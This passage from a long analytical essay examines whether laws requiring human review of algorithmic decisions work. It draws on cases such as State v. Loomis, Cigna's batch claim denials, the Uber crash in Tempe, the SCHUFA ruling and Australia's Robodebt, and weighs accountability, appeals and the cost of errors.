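Almost every law benefits someone and has a public-interest justification, so anyone looking for bootleggers and Baptists will usually find them. Yandle wrote in 1999 that "they are everywhere", and Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist*, calls the phenomenon universal. They meant this as support for the theory, but it is also a weakness, because a theory that fits every law can't distinguish suspicious laws from sound ones. An article in ProMarket makes a similar complaint about Stigler's work, listing as one of its weaknesses his overclaim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

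The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory fits either outcome of the Colorado bill, so no one could have predicted the result from the theory alone. If the bill had become law, a critic could have credited an alliance between drivers who wanted jobs and people who feared crashes. Governor Polis vetoed it, and the theory can explain that too, with the driverless-truck companies as the bootleggers and his hopes for safer roads as the Baptist argument.

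A defender of Yandle can answer that he was explaining why some kinds of regulation last, and that one veto is not a fair test of that. Testing it would take a comparison across states, like the one Stigler made with truck weights. The economic explanation would gain support if states were more likely to pass operator requirements where truck drivers are numerous and well organised, and the safety explanation would if states passed them mainly where roads are steep and winters severe. But there are too few laws to compare, since Colorado's two bills were vetoed and, according to the Reason Foundation, no state has enacted a statutory ban on driverless trucks.

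## Whether mandated review makes unsafe systems acceptable

A human-in-the-loop rule can do harm even if nobody who supports it has anything to gain. Green argues that these rules lead governments to use faulty algorithms, because the promise of human review makes the algorithms look safer than they are. His argument has four steps:

1. Reviewers cannot reliably do what the rule assumes, such as catch errors and correct bias.
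2. The rule still makes the system lawful and reassures officials and the public.
3. Governments therefore adopt faulty systems that they would otherwise have refused or repaired.
4. When such a system does harm, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the people who built or chose it.

Automation bias and the other problems described earlier give the first step considerable support, but it isn't true of every reviewer. Green mentions a study in which Allegheny County staff overrode many errors made by their child-welfare screening tool.

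The third step is harder to establish, because it depends on what governments would have done without the rule. If they would have used the same system anyway, an ineffective review wastes time but doesn't expose anyone to a system they would otherwise have avoided. The fourth step doesn't depend on the first. Green thinks even good reviewers would draw attention away from the officials and companies responsible for a system.

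### Whether oversight reassures people

Governments cite human review as a reason to permit or defend a system. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for some purposes, but only if high-impact decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". Allegheny County wrote that its screening tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own discretion. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that a person had to review.

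Green objects that such agencies make two conflicting claims, that the machine is better than people and that people will correct it. Both claims can be true, since a less accurate reviewer can still catch some errors, but an agency that makes them should be able to say which mistakes its staff catch.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* summarises strong evidence that human oversight makes the public more willing to accept AI, and much weaker evidence that it reduces the risks. A patient may expect a doctor who oversees an AI to notice its mistakes, explain its diagnosis or listen to an objection, but the doctor may not understand how the AI reached the diagnosis, or may have no authority to change it.

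The article gives no effect sizes, and one study it cites is less favourable than the article's summary suggests. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people identical medical advice and told them it came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. Human oversight therefore doesn't always overcome people's distrust.

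To test Green's second step properly, researchers would have to vary the quality of the review as well as whether they mention it. If people knew what share of errors a system's reviewer caught, and trusted the system equally whether that share was 10% or 90%, the reassurance would be unwarranted. Researchers would also have to study the officials who buy these systems, because the public's opinion is only one influence on them.

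### Risk scores in State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

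Loomis could check the answers about his criminal history that went into the scores, but not how COMPAS weighed them, because its maker treated the weighting as a trade secret. He argued that the scores violated his right to due process. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the state's Supreme Court that judges may consider the scores. The court said that letting a score determine a sentence would raise constitutional problems, but it expected judges to use their discretion in each case.

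The court also barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report containing a score must include a warning to judges that the calculation is secret and that the score describes groups, not individuals. The warning must also state that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities, that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing, and that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population.

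This fits Green's second step well. The court knew that nobody had finished checking the program's accuracy in Wisconsin. It could have barred the scores until somebody did, but instead it asked judges to bear the problem in mind. A judge can't do much with that warning, because the court didn't say how far off the scores are likely to be, or in which direction. The opinion also cites a 2010 California study in which COMPAS met the conventional standard of accuracy for predicting reoffending in general, but not for violent reoffending.

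equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, used the decision to promote the tool. Its notice, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, is headlined "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though it also quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limitations and cautions.

Green finds a contradiction in the ruling. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge said it would have been the same without the scores. But scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may never do that. A defender of the court can reply that several sentences may be reasonable on the same facts, and that a score could move a judge from one to another even though other reasons would support either. The court also allowed scores to help identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, though this is hard to reconcile with its rule that a score may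 not determine who goes to prison.

The justices themselves had trouble with the distinction. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote a separate opinion to clarify that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, because the majority had sometimes used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. Justice Shirley Abrahamson added in the same case that a judge must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. Written reasons make an appeal easier, but they can't show whether a score changed the decision if the judge doesn't know. A critic quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* predicts that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely.

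Loomis only partly supports the third step. The court would probably have refused to let COMPAS decide sentences without a judge's discretion, but nobody had proposed that. The realistic alternative was a judge with no score, and the court distrusted judges' intuition too. Barring the scores would have kept an untested program out of the courtroom, but the court had no evidence on whether judges would have sentenced better without them.

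### Cigna's claim denials

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months by signing off on batches that software had flagged. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Many states require a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each, they would have needed 25,000 hours. An average that low also suggests that they didn't open most of the files.

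Cigna replied that the software was a simple tool that matched treatments with diagnoses and helped the company pay routine claims faster. It added that these reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. That timing reduces the medical danger, but a patient whose claim Cigna wrongly rejected could still have to pay the bill.

If ProPublica's account is right, this was rubber-stamping on a large scale, and the doctors' signatures made the rejections look legal. But Cigna might still have used the software if the states had not required a doctor, because an insurer that saves money by rejecting claims in bulk would probably save slightly more by leaving the doctors out. The requirement at least gave patients and regulators something specific to complain about.

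### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though that person had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the system and the people behind it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) warn that a faulty system may stay in use as a result.

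Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. With that error rate, officers should assume a match is wrong until they find other evidence. The officers in this case deserve some blame for not doing so, and so do the people who gave them such an inaccurate system.

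The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 is a harder test of Elish's idea. Uber's car detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, as she pushed a bicycle across the road, but its software kept reclassifying her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and had not designed that software to alert the operator. It had also cut the employees in each car from two to one.

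The NTSB found that the immediate cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators inadequately and doing too little to keep them alert. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

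The criminal case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because only the person nearest to the crash was prosecuted. But Vasquez had working brakes, and the NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber also faced consequences: it settled with members of Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona. When it resumed tests on public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in each car and left the emergency braking on. Blaming the operator therefore didn't remove all the pressure on Uber to make its cars safer.

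Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human oversight into five groups: the machine, the organisation of the work, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. At least the first four played a part in Tempe. The software misjudged what it had detected, Uber left one person to do a monotonous job, the car gave her no warning, and she looked away. Investigators who looked only at the operator's conduct would miss three failures that could recur with a more careful operator.

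How much blame a reviewer deserves should also depend on how much they could have changed. Chiodo and colleagues describe an automated process as a computation during which a person may have to answer questions, and they count only the questions whose answers can affect the result. They call the arrangement "trivial monitoring" if there are no such questions and the person can only stop the process or let it continue, an "endpoint action" if the person answers one at the end, and an "involved interaction" if there are several.

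A driver using a route planner may be able to accept or reject one route, choose from a list, or work with the planner on the timing, stops and type of road. Someone who can only accept or reject a machine's answer can still prevent harm, but can't reasonably take responsibility for how the machine produced it. Chiodo and colleagues argue that deeper involvement makes the process easier to explain but makes it harder to tell whose mistake caused a bad result.

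### What would happen without the mandate

Without a human-in-the-loop rule, a government might refuse a faulty system and leave the decisions to people, run the system with no review, or use another safeguard, such as more testing before adoption. Only refusal would support Green's claim that the rule leads governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have turned down. Using another safeguard would support a different complaint, that the rule replaces a better safeguard.

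Let a, b and c be the probabilities of these three outcomes. The rule then increases the expected number of wrong decisions if

errors with mandated review > a × errors by people alone + b × errors by the system alone + c × errors with the other safeguard

Suppose that in 1,000 decisions people make 150 errors by themselves, while the system makes 200 alone, 170 with mandated review and 120 with better testing. Suppose also that without the rule there is a 20% chance that the government would refuse the system, a 70% chance that it would run it without review and a 10% chance that it would test it better. The expected number of errors without the rule is then 182, so the rule prevents 12. If the chance of refusal is instead 60% and the chance of running it without review is 30%, the expected number is 162, so the rule adds eight errors even though the reviewers are equally good.

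Refusing the system helps in this example because people make fewer errors without it. If they made 250 errors without it, Green's argument would fail on accuracy even if the government were certain to refuse the system. The government might still have other good reasons to refuse, such as protecting civil liberties.

There is little direct evidence about which outcome is most likely. Green relies on cases and reasoning, and doesn't compare the systems adopted by similar governments with and without a rule. One of his own observations also weakens the third step. He points out that people already make the final decision in most high-stakes government uses of algorithms, so laws against solely automated decisions often change nothing. A law that doesn't change how an agency works is unlikely to be why it bought the algorithm. Agencies can also reassure the public without any law by adopting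 their own human review policy.

Several American jurisdictions have banned police facial recognition, while Washington State permitted it with conditions. Green is right about Washington's law if legislators would have voted for a ban without the option of requiring human review. If they would have passed nothing, police could probably have used facial recognition with no duty to review its results. Researchers could look for evidence in the bill's earlier drafts, the failed amendments and what undecided legislators said about their votes.

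Refusal is most plausible where courts or voters would not accept a machine deciding alone, as in criminal sentencing. It is much less plausible for routine business decisions, where automation saves money and attracts little attention. California employers could already use automated scores in dismissals before SB 947, and nothing suggests that most would have given them up if the legislature had rejected the bill. Green wrote about governments, and his argument is weaker against laws that regulate private employers.

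In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software was not ready to drive without an operator. Without one, the company would have had to keep the car off public roads, perhaps on a closed track. Having a person aboard made the tests look acceptable, but Uber needed that person whether or not a law required one.

### How EU law treats token review

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with part of this problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions, so Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply to it.

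The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. Otherwise the law would have a gap. A lender could say that an employee had made the decision, even if the employee could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would say that it had decided nothing.

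After this judgment, Article 22 applies to a score even if a bank employee approves whatever the score suggests. The agency needs one of the exceptions described earlier, such as the person's consent, and has to provide the safeguards that go with it. But the court did not say how much influence counts as drawing "strongly" on a score.

One obvious test of human review is how often the reviewer disagrees with the system. According to Green, European and British guidance warns that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with risk assessments such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Making such a figure a target would be harmful. If a system gets 10 of 1,000 outputs wrong and its reviewers must reject 100, they will overturn at least 90 right ones. Even if they catch every error and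 replace it correctly, accuracy falls from 99% to 91%. A better test would be whether reviewers catch errors planted in the system's outputs.

The AI Act raises a similar question about when human involvement should relieve a company of its duties. A system for one of the high-risk uses in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only minor work, such as sorting documents, and does not profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a provider can't get this exemption simply by requiring human involvement.

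For example, a system that shows a benefits official the relevant laws and guidance may be exempt, but one that recommends how to decide a particular claim is not, even though the official makes the final decision in both cases. Another exemption covers systems that compare completed human decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies. Such a system may lead to a changed decision only after "proper human review", which the European Commission interprets as a meaningful and comprehensive review that also considers what the original decision-maker took into account.

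The European Commission published the draft guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026. The Commission acknowledges in the introduction that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The draft addresses companies that add a token reviewer to avoid the high-risk rules. Green worries more broadly that even full compliance will reassure people too much. The Act partly addresses this by requiring high-risk systems to be accurate as well as subject to oversight, so a provider can't lawfully substitute a reviewer for a working system. That protection depends on providers classifying their systems correctly. Each provider first assesses for itself whether its system is exempt, and if it gets this wrong, it may sell the system for some time before a regulator notices.

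## Answerability and the right to contest a decision

Besides an accurate result, a woman who loses her benefits because of an automated decision may want an explanation, a chance to put her side to someone who can change the outcome, and somebody to take responsibility if the decision was wrong. Defenders of human-in-the-loop rules argue that only a human decision-maker can give her these things. If they are right, a mandate might be worth keeping even where reviewers catch few errors.

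### What the two ideas mean

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Answerability, as defined earlier, covers this whole relationship, although Bovens associates the word mainly with the forum's questions.

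The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or a call to resign. But Bovens insists that some must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. A company that publishes its algorithm is therefore not accountable for it unless someone can also question the company about the algorithm and impose consequences for its mistakes.

A decision can be contestable even if nobody answers for it. Suppose a city's software fines a driver for not paying to park, and cancels the fine as soon as she uploads her receipt. Nobody has explained the mistake, and the software may fine her again next week. The reverse happens when a minister resigns over a faulty benefits system but the people it refused have no way to reopen their cases.

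Under SB 947, employers answer to California's Labor Commissioner, and some of their notices to workers must name a human contact. If that contact can explain a dismissal but can't reverse it, the worker still can't contest the decision in any useful sense.

### The roles a reviewer can play

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons why a law might require a person to take part in a decision. Several have little to do with accuracy. These five matter most for answerability and contestability:

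| Role | What the person does | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Changes wrong, biased or unsuitable outputs | A high catch rate and a low false override rate |
| Justifying | Gives the affected person reasons | An understanding of how the system reached its output |
| Protecting dignity | Treats the affected person as more than a set of data | Time to listen and, arguably, power to change the result |
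| Bearing responsibility | Answers for the decision | The power, information, judgment and time to make it |
| Slowing the process | Limits how quickly decisions take effect | Only a pace slower than the machine's |

The remaining four are to act as a backup when the system breaks down, show that somebody has done something about automation, preserve a job, and connect the system with its users.

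A rule can fail at one of these purposes and succeed at another. In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. Crootof and colleagues note that regulators could slow this trading by requiring a person to approve each trade, even a person who knew nothing about the shares. A caseworker who rarely catches the software's mistakes may still explain its decisions well, and a radiologist may catch nearly all such mistakes without ever speaking to a patient.

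The roles can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues point out that a rule protecting doctors' jobs is not worth having if the doctors it protects injure more patients. They add that legislators seldom make clear which role they have in mind, so nobody can tell whether the law has worked. Defenders can use this vagueness to move from accuracy to dignity to responsibility as evidence undermines each justification, but nobody can test a rule whose justification keeps changing.

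A reviewer's reasons help only if they are the real reasons for the decision. Someone who doesn't understand a score can still invent a plausible explanation for it, which may persuade the affected person not to appeal. According to Crootof and colleagues, French administrative law addresses this by requiring an official to be able to explain the basis of an algorithm's recommendation. They also cite a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI had contributed to it, but cared far more about whether the data had been gathered for that decision or compiled by another company. A government that wants people to accept its decisions might therefore gain more from restricting where its data comes from than from adding a reviewer.

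### Dignity and individual justice

Some European lawyers argue that a machine degrades a person when it makes an important decision about her, because it reduces her to her data. On this view, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. It is hard to see how this could justify a reviewer who spends a second on each file, since someone who never reads about the person reduces her to data just as much. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which the reviewer protects dignity through actions such as listening to her or letting her object.

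A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives a better reason for wanting a human in particular. It argues that courts and agencies owe people a hearing before someone who can grasp, from experience, what a prison term or the loss of benefits would mean. Software can record that a claimant has no other income, but it has no experience of hunger. The argument is strongest where the law lets the decision-maker show mercy or weigh hardship, and weaker where the only question is whether a payment arrived on time.

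Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, connects human review with individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. A predictive model can't do this, because it treats a person according to what happened to others who resemble her in the data. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that assumes the patient can have a blood transfusion when it estimates the risk of an operation. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion can see that the estimate doesn't apply.

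People generalise too. The bail judges, for example, gave weight to race and other demographic factors. Individual treatment also has a drawback, because two people in the same position may get different results from different officials. And a reviewer provides individual justice only if they look at something beyond the system's output.

### Must the person who answers also decide?

The defenders' argument from answerability has two premises and a conclusion:

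1. If a decision seriously affects someone, somebody must give her the reasons and answer for them.
2. A machine can't answer for anything, because it has no duty to explain itself and nothing to lose.
3. A person must therefore make the decision.

The second premise holds up well. Software can produce an explanation, but a court can't fine the software or remove it from office. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because Bovens's actor can be an organisation. A bank can explain its lending rules to a court, pay damages and change its scoring model, even if no employee looked at a particular application.

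Defenders could repair the argument by adding that whoever hears a person's case must also decide it. American law has long recognised this principle, which Jotwell cites from the Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States*. If an official listens to a claimant but software makes the final decision, the hearing is a formality. However, an official who hears an appeal and can decide the case afresh also satisfies the principle. Such an appeal gives anyone who objects a right to a human decision, without requiring a person to approve the thousands of decisions that nobody contests.

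Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues against a general right to have a human decide. Human minds can be as opaque as machines, and a machine's biases often come from human decisions in its training data. He suggests that people might be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision from a system that must respect fairness, privacy and due process.

Crootof and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that courts have ways of questioning people and finding the flaws in their reasoning, while an algorithm's failures can be difficult to identify afterwards. They also acknowledge research suggesting that people often don't know why they chose as they did. A judge's written reasons may still be useful, because a higher court can check whether they fit the law and the facts. An organisation could give similar reasons for an automated decision if the system's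 rules are simple enough to write down, but this would be much harder with a model that weighs thousands of factors in ways its developers can't explain.

Two proposals show how the law could protect people without requiring a reviewer for every decision. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron wanted American agencies to use systems that record the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the affected person could challenge either. Officials hearing a case would have to explain how far they had relied on the computer. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a legal right to challenge significant AI decisions, and compare laws that prescribe the procedure in detail with laws that leave more of it to the organisation making the decision.

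### Holding the right person responsible

When the organisation is answerable for a decision, responsibility can spread so thinly among managers, programmers and suppliers that none of them has much reason to be careful, and shareholders or taxpayers pay the fine. Defenders of human-in-the-loop rules can fairly say that a named reviewer at least has a personal stake in each decision.

But the reviewer is often the wrong person to hold responsible. Crootof and colleagues think holding the reviewer responsible is legitimate only if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the reviewer is what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result they couldn't have changed. The moral crumple zone described earlier is a version of this in which blaming the reviewer also protects the system and its makers.

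Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship after its crew lost track of which control station was steering. The touchscreen showed this, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers. It held the captain answerable for the collision, but not the people who had designed or bought the controls.

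Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, proposes putting the legal duties on the organisations that develop and use AI. American courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by its size, L. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

A company is negligent if it skips a $20,000 test that would prevent a 1% chance of $5 million in harm, because the expected harm is $50,000. Htin argues that for the reviewer, B, the burden of taking precautions, can be impossibly high. A hospital may buy a system because it detects patterns in scans that no human eye can see, and no amount of effort would let a doctor verify those patterns.

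Under Htin's proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it gave a person this job without designing the work around what people can do. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This puts the duty on those who can change the system. But a developer with complete paperwork could escape liability for a dangerous product, much as a company can now point to a reviewer who signs everything.

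Sometimes there may be nobody it would be fair to blame, for example when a system that learned from data does harm its developers could not have foreseen. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and closing it is a common reason for requiring a human decision-maker. John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some of these gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, every option wrongs someone. The person who decides may feel guilty for years, and leaving the decision to a machine could remove that burden.

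Danaher's argument applies to few of the decisions that these laws cover. Dismissing a worker over a low score may be unpleasant, but the employer should still have to justify it. Leaving a decision to a machine can relieve an individual of guilt, but the organisation remains answerable for it. Even if nobody deserves blame for who got a ventilator, the hospital can explain to the family how it chose.

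### Australia's Robodebt scheme

In Australia, each fortnight's welfare payment depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. In July 2016, the government introduced an online system, known as Robodebt, that compared the earnings people had reported with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply more detail, the system spread the yearly income evenly across fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

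Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 in earnings for every fortnight she was on benefits, when she had earned nothing, and issue a debt notice for money she had been entitled to.

Previously, a computer found about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. The new system could send 20,000 notices a week. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the later public inquiry, which found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this phase.

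Robodebt also shifted the work of correcting errors to recipients. They now had to show that they owed nothing, rather than the department having to establish that they owed money. Some needed payslips older than the tax office tells people to keep, and some had to make repayments while they disputed the debt. Recipients had a formal right to appeal to a tribunal, but Allens Hub (2023), a research centre on technology and law, told the inquiry that there was "no functional appeals process".

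In November 2019, the government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for raising debts from averaged income. The next year, it settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. A new government set up a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, which reported in July 2023. Its main finding, according to an official overview from Australia's financial regulator (APRA, 2024), was that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister's statement (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

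The government had expected to save A$1.5 billion. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's account that cites the commission, the scheme claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people and cost the government a net A$565 million. That figure leaves out what happened to the recipients, including the suicides that some families attributed to the debt notices.

### Whether a reviewer would have stopped Robodebt

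IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who took the report's key message to be that "There should have been a human in the loop." The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) calls for a clear way to seek review, explanations in plain language, publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a body to audit automated decisions. It also calls for more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. It does not recommend that a person make or approve every decision, although iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's view that automated systems need "human agency" at their centre.

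A reviewer might have done little to correct the errors. The main fault was the averaging rule, which people had chosen, and a caseworker told to apply it would have approved the debts. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023) describes the commissioner's dismay at dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Junior staff who objected would have been opposing their own senior officials.

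A reviewer might have done much more to slow the scheme down. Staff had previously carried out 20,000 investigations a year, and the scheme sent that many notices in a week. If the law had required a proper investigation before each notice, the department would have had to hire far more people or send far fewer notices. Most of the wrong notices might never have gone out, even if the investigators were bad at spotting a flaw in the rule. A duty merely to approve each notice would not have had this effect, because staff could have signed each one in seconds.

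Robodebt also counts against critics who believe that appeals are enough. The commissioner found it disheartening that the Ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and other watchdogs had not really hindered the scheme. Her recommendations suggest one reason. She recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its first-instance social security rulings when they involved important points of law, and that the department tell senior officials about such rulings. If neither happens, a recipient who wins gets her own debt cancelled, but the system keeps sending the same wrong notice to other recipients.

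The people in charge of Robodebt eventually had to answer for it, although no caseworker had approved the debts. The commission questioned ministers and officials in public and referred some individuals to other bodies for investigation. In 2024, an inquiry found that a former head of the department had breached the public service's rules 13 times, partly by misrepresenting legal advice. This supports the view that a law can make people answerable for a system without requiring a person to review each decision. But the finding came eight years after the system started, and only after a change of government.

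### Review before a decision and challenge afterwards

Appeals have two advantages over review in advance. The person appealing often has information the system lacks, such as the date she lost her job, and staff spend time only on disputed decisions. Appeals fail when people don't know about the decision, can't face the process, or suffer the harm before anyone hears their case.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the right decisions would leave 680 wrong. If there is no reviewer, but 10% of the people who received wrong decisions appeal and 80% of them win, 920 decisions stay wrong. To match the reviewer, 40% of those people would have to appeal. But if the reviewer wrongly changes 5% of the right decisions, 950 end up wrong, so appeals do slightly better even at the 10% rate, and cost much less.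 This assumes that nobody wins an appeal they should lose.

Many wrong decisions can go uncorrected even when appeals often succeed. A high success rate may be a warning sign, because people with a strong case but little time or confidence to appeal probably received wrong decisions too.

Michigan's unemployment agency relied on claimants to contest false accusations of fraud. Its MIDAS system made the accusations and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many claimants never checked. If they didn't reply, the agency began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

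These figures are weaker evidence for review in advance than they appear, because the two groups of cases probably differed. To cut the share of wrong accusations from 93% to 44% without dropping any correct ones, reviewers would have had to reject about 94% of the wrong ones, which is far better than reviewers managed in most of the experiments described earlier. The figures do show that a right to object gives little protection if the agency treats a failure to respond as an admission of guilt. They also show that human review doesn't guarantee accuracy, since nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still wrong.

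The United Kingdom has moved towards letting people challenge automated decisions after they are made. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the general restriction on significant decisions made solely by automated means, but kept a stricter rule for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 of the GDPR requires similar safeguards, but organisations in the EU can make such decisions only under one of its exceptions. The British approach avoids reviewing decisions that nobody disputes. It also leaves more of the work to the affected person, as Robodebt did, so its success depends on whether people receive clear notices and can get help to respond.

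What happens during an appeal matters as much as the right to one. The Robodebt commission recommended that the government generally stop collecting a debt while the recipient disputes it. Then a wrong notice still causes worry and paperwork, but the recipient keeps her money until someone has looked at her case. A court can't give a defendant back the weeks he spent in jail waiting for a hearing, so the case for requiring a human decision beforehand is much stronger for jail than for debt collection.

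An appeal must also reach someone who can change the result. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) claims that under newer automated systems in Australia, a reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. This would be close to the arrangements Chiodo and colleagues warn about, in which a system prompts a person for a judgment and then doesn't use it. A second assessment might correct a mistyped income, but it would repeat an error like Robodebt's averaging, because that error was in the rule.

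The Australian Government accepted the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, and later consulted on a legal framework for automated decisions. The Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre in Sydney, argued in response that both law and policy needed reform to prevent another Robodebt. In April 2026, The New Daily complained that neither the framework nor the audit body yet existed.

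## Human review as a capacity to catch new failures and reverse course

The defenders' other main reply is that human review works like insurance. It may make routine decisions slightly worse, but it can still be worthwhile if it limits the damage from a rare disaster. Defenders who make this reply can accept the argument from error for everyday decisions, but they have to show that people catch the disasters, or can at least stop the system and take over when one begins.

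### Weighing errors by the harm they do

The break-even formula can also weigh errors by the harm they do. Let L be the loss when a wrong output takes effect and d the loss when a reviewer replaces a right output with a wrong one. With p, c and f as before, review pays if

p × c × L > (1 − p) × f × d

Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time, and its reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the right outputs. In 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects three and spoils about 20, so accuracy falls by 1.68 percentage points. Review still reduces the total harm if an uncaught system error does more than 6.6 times as much harm as a false override. The required ratio rises quickly as the system improves or the reviewer gets worse:

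| Share of outputs that are wrong | Ratio of L to d needed if the reviewer catches 50% of errors | If 30% | If 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 67 | 200 |

Wages and delay raise these thresholds. If a false override costs €100 and each review takes €2.67 of an employee's time, as in the earlier lending example, 1,000 reviews cost €2,670 in wages on top of about €1,980 in false overrides. The three corrections must then save more than €1,550 each, or 15.5 times the cost of a false override.

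A false override can do at least as much harm as a failure to override when needed. A mistaken human answer led a Waymo to pass a school bus, which could have killed a child.

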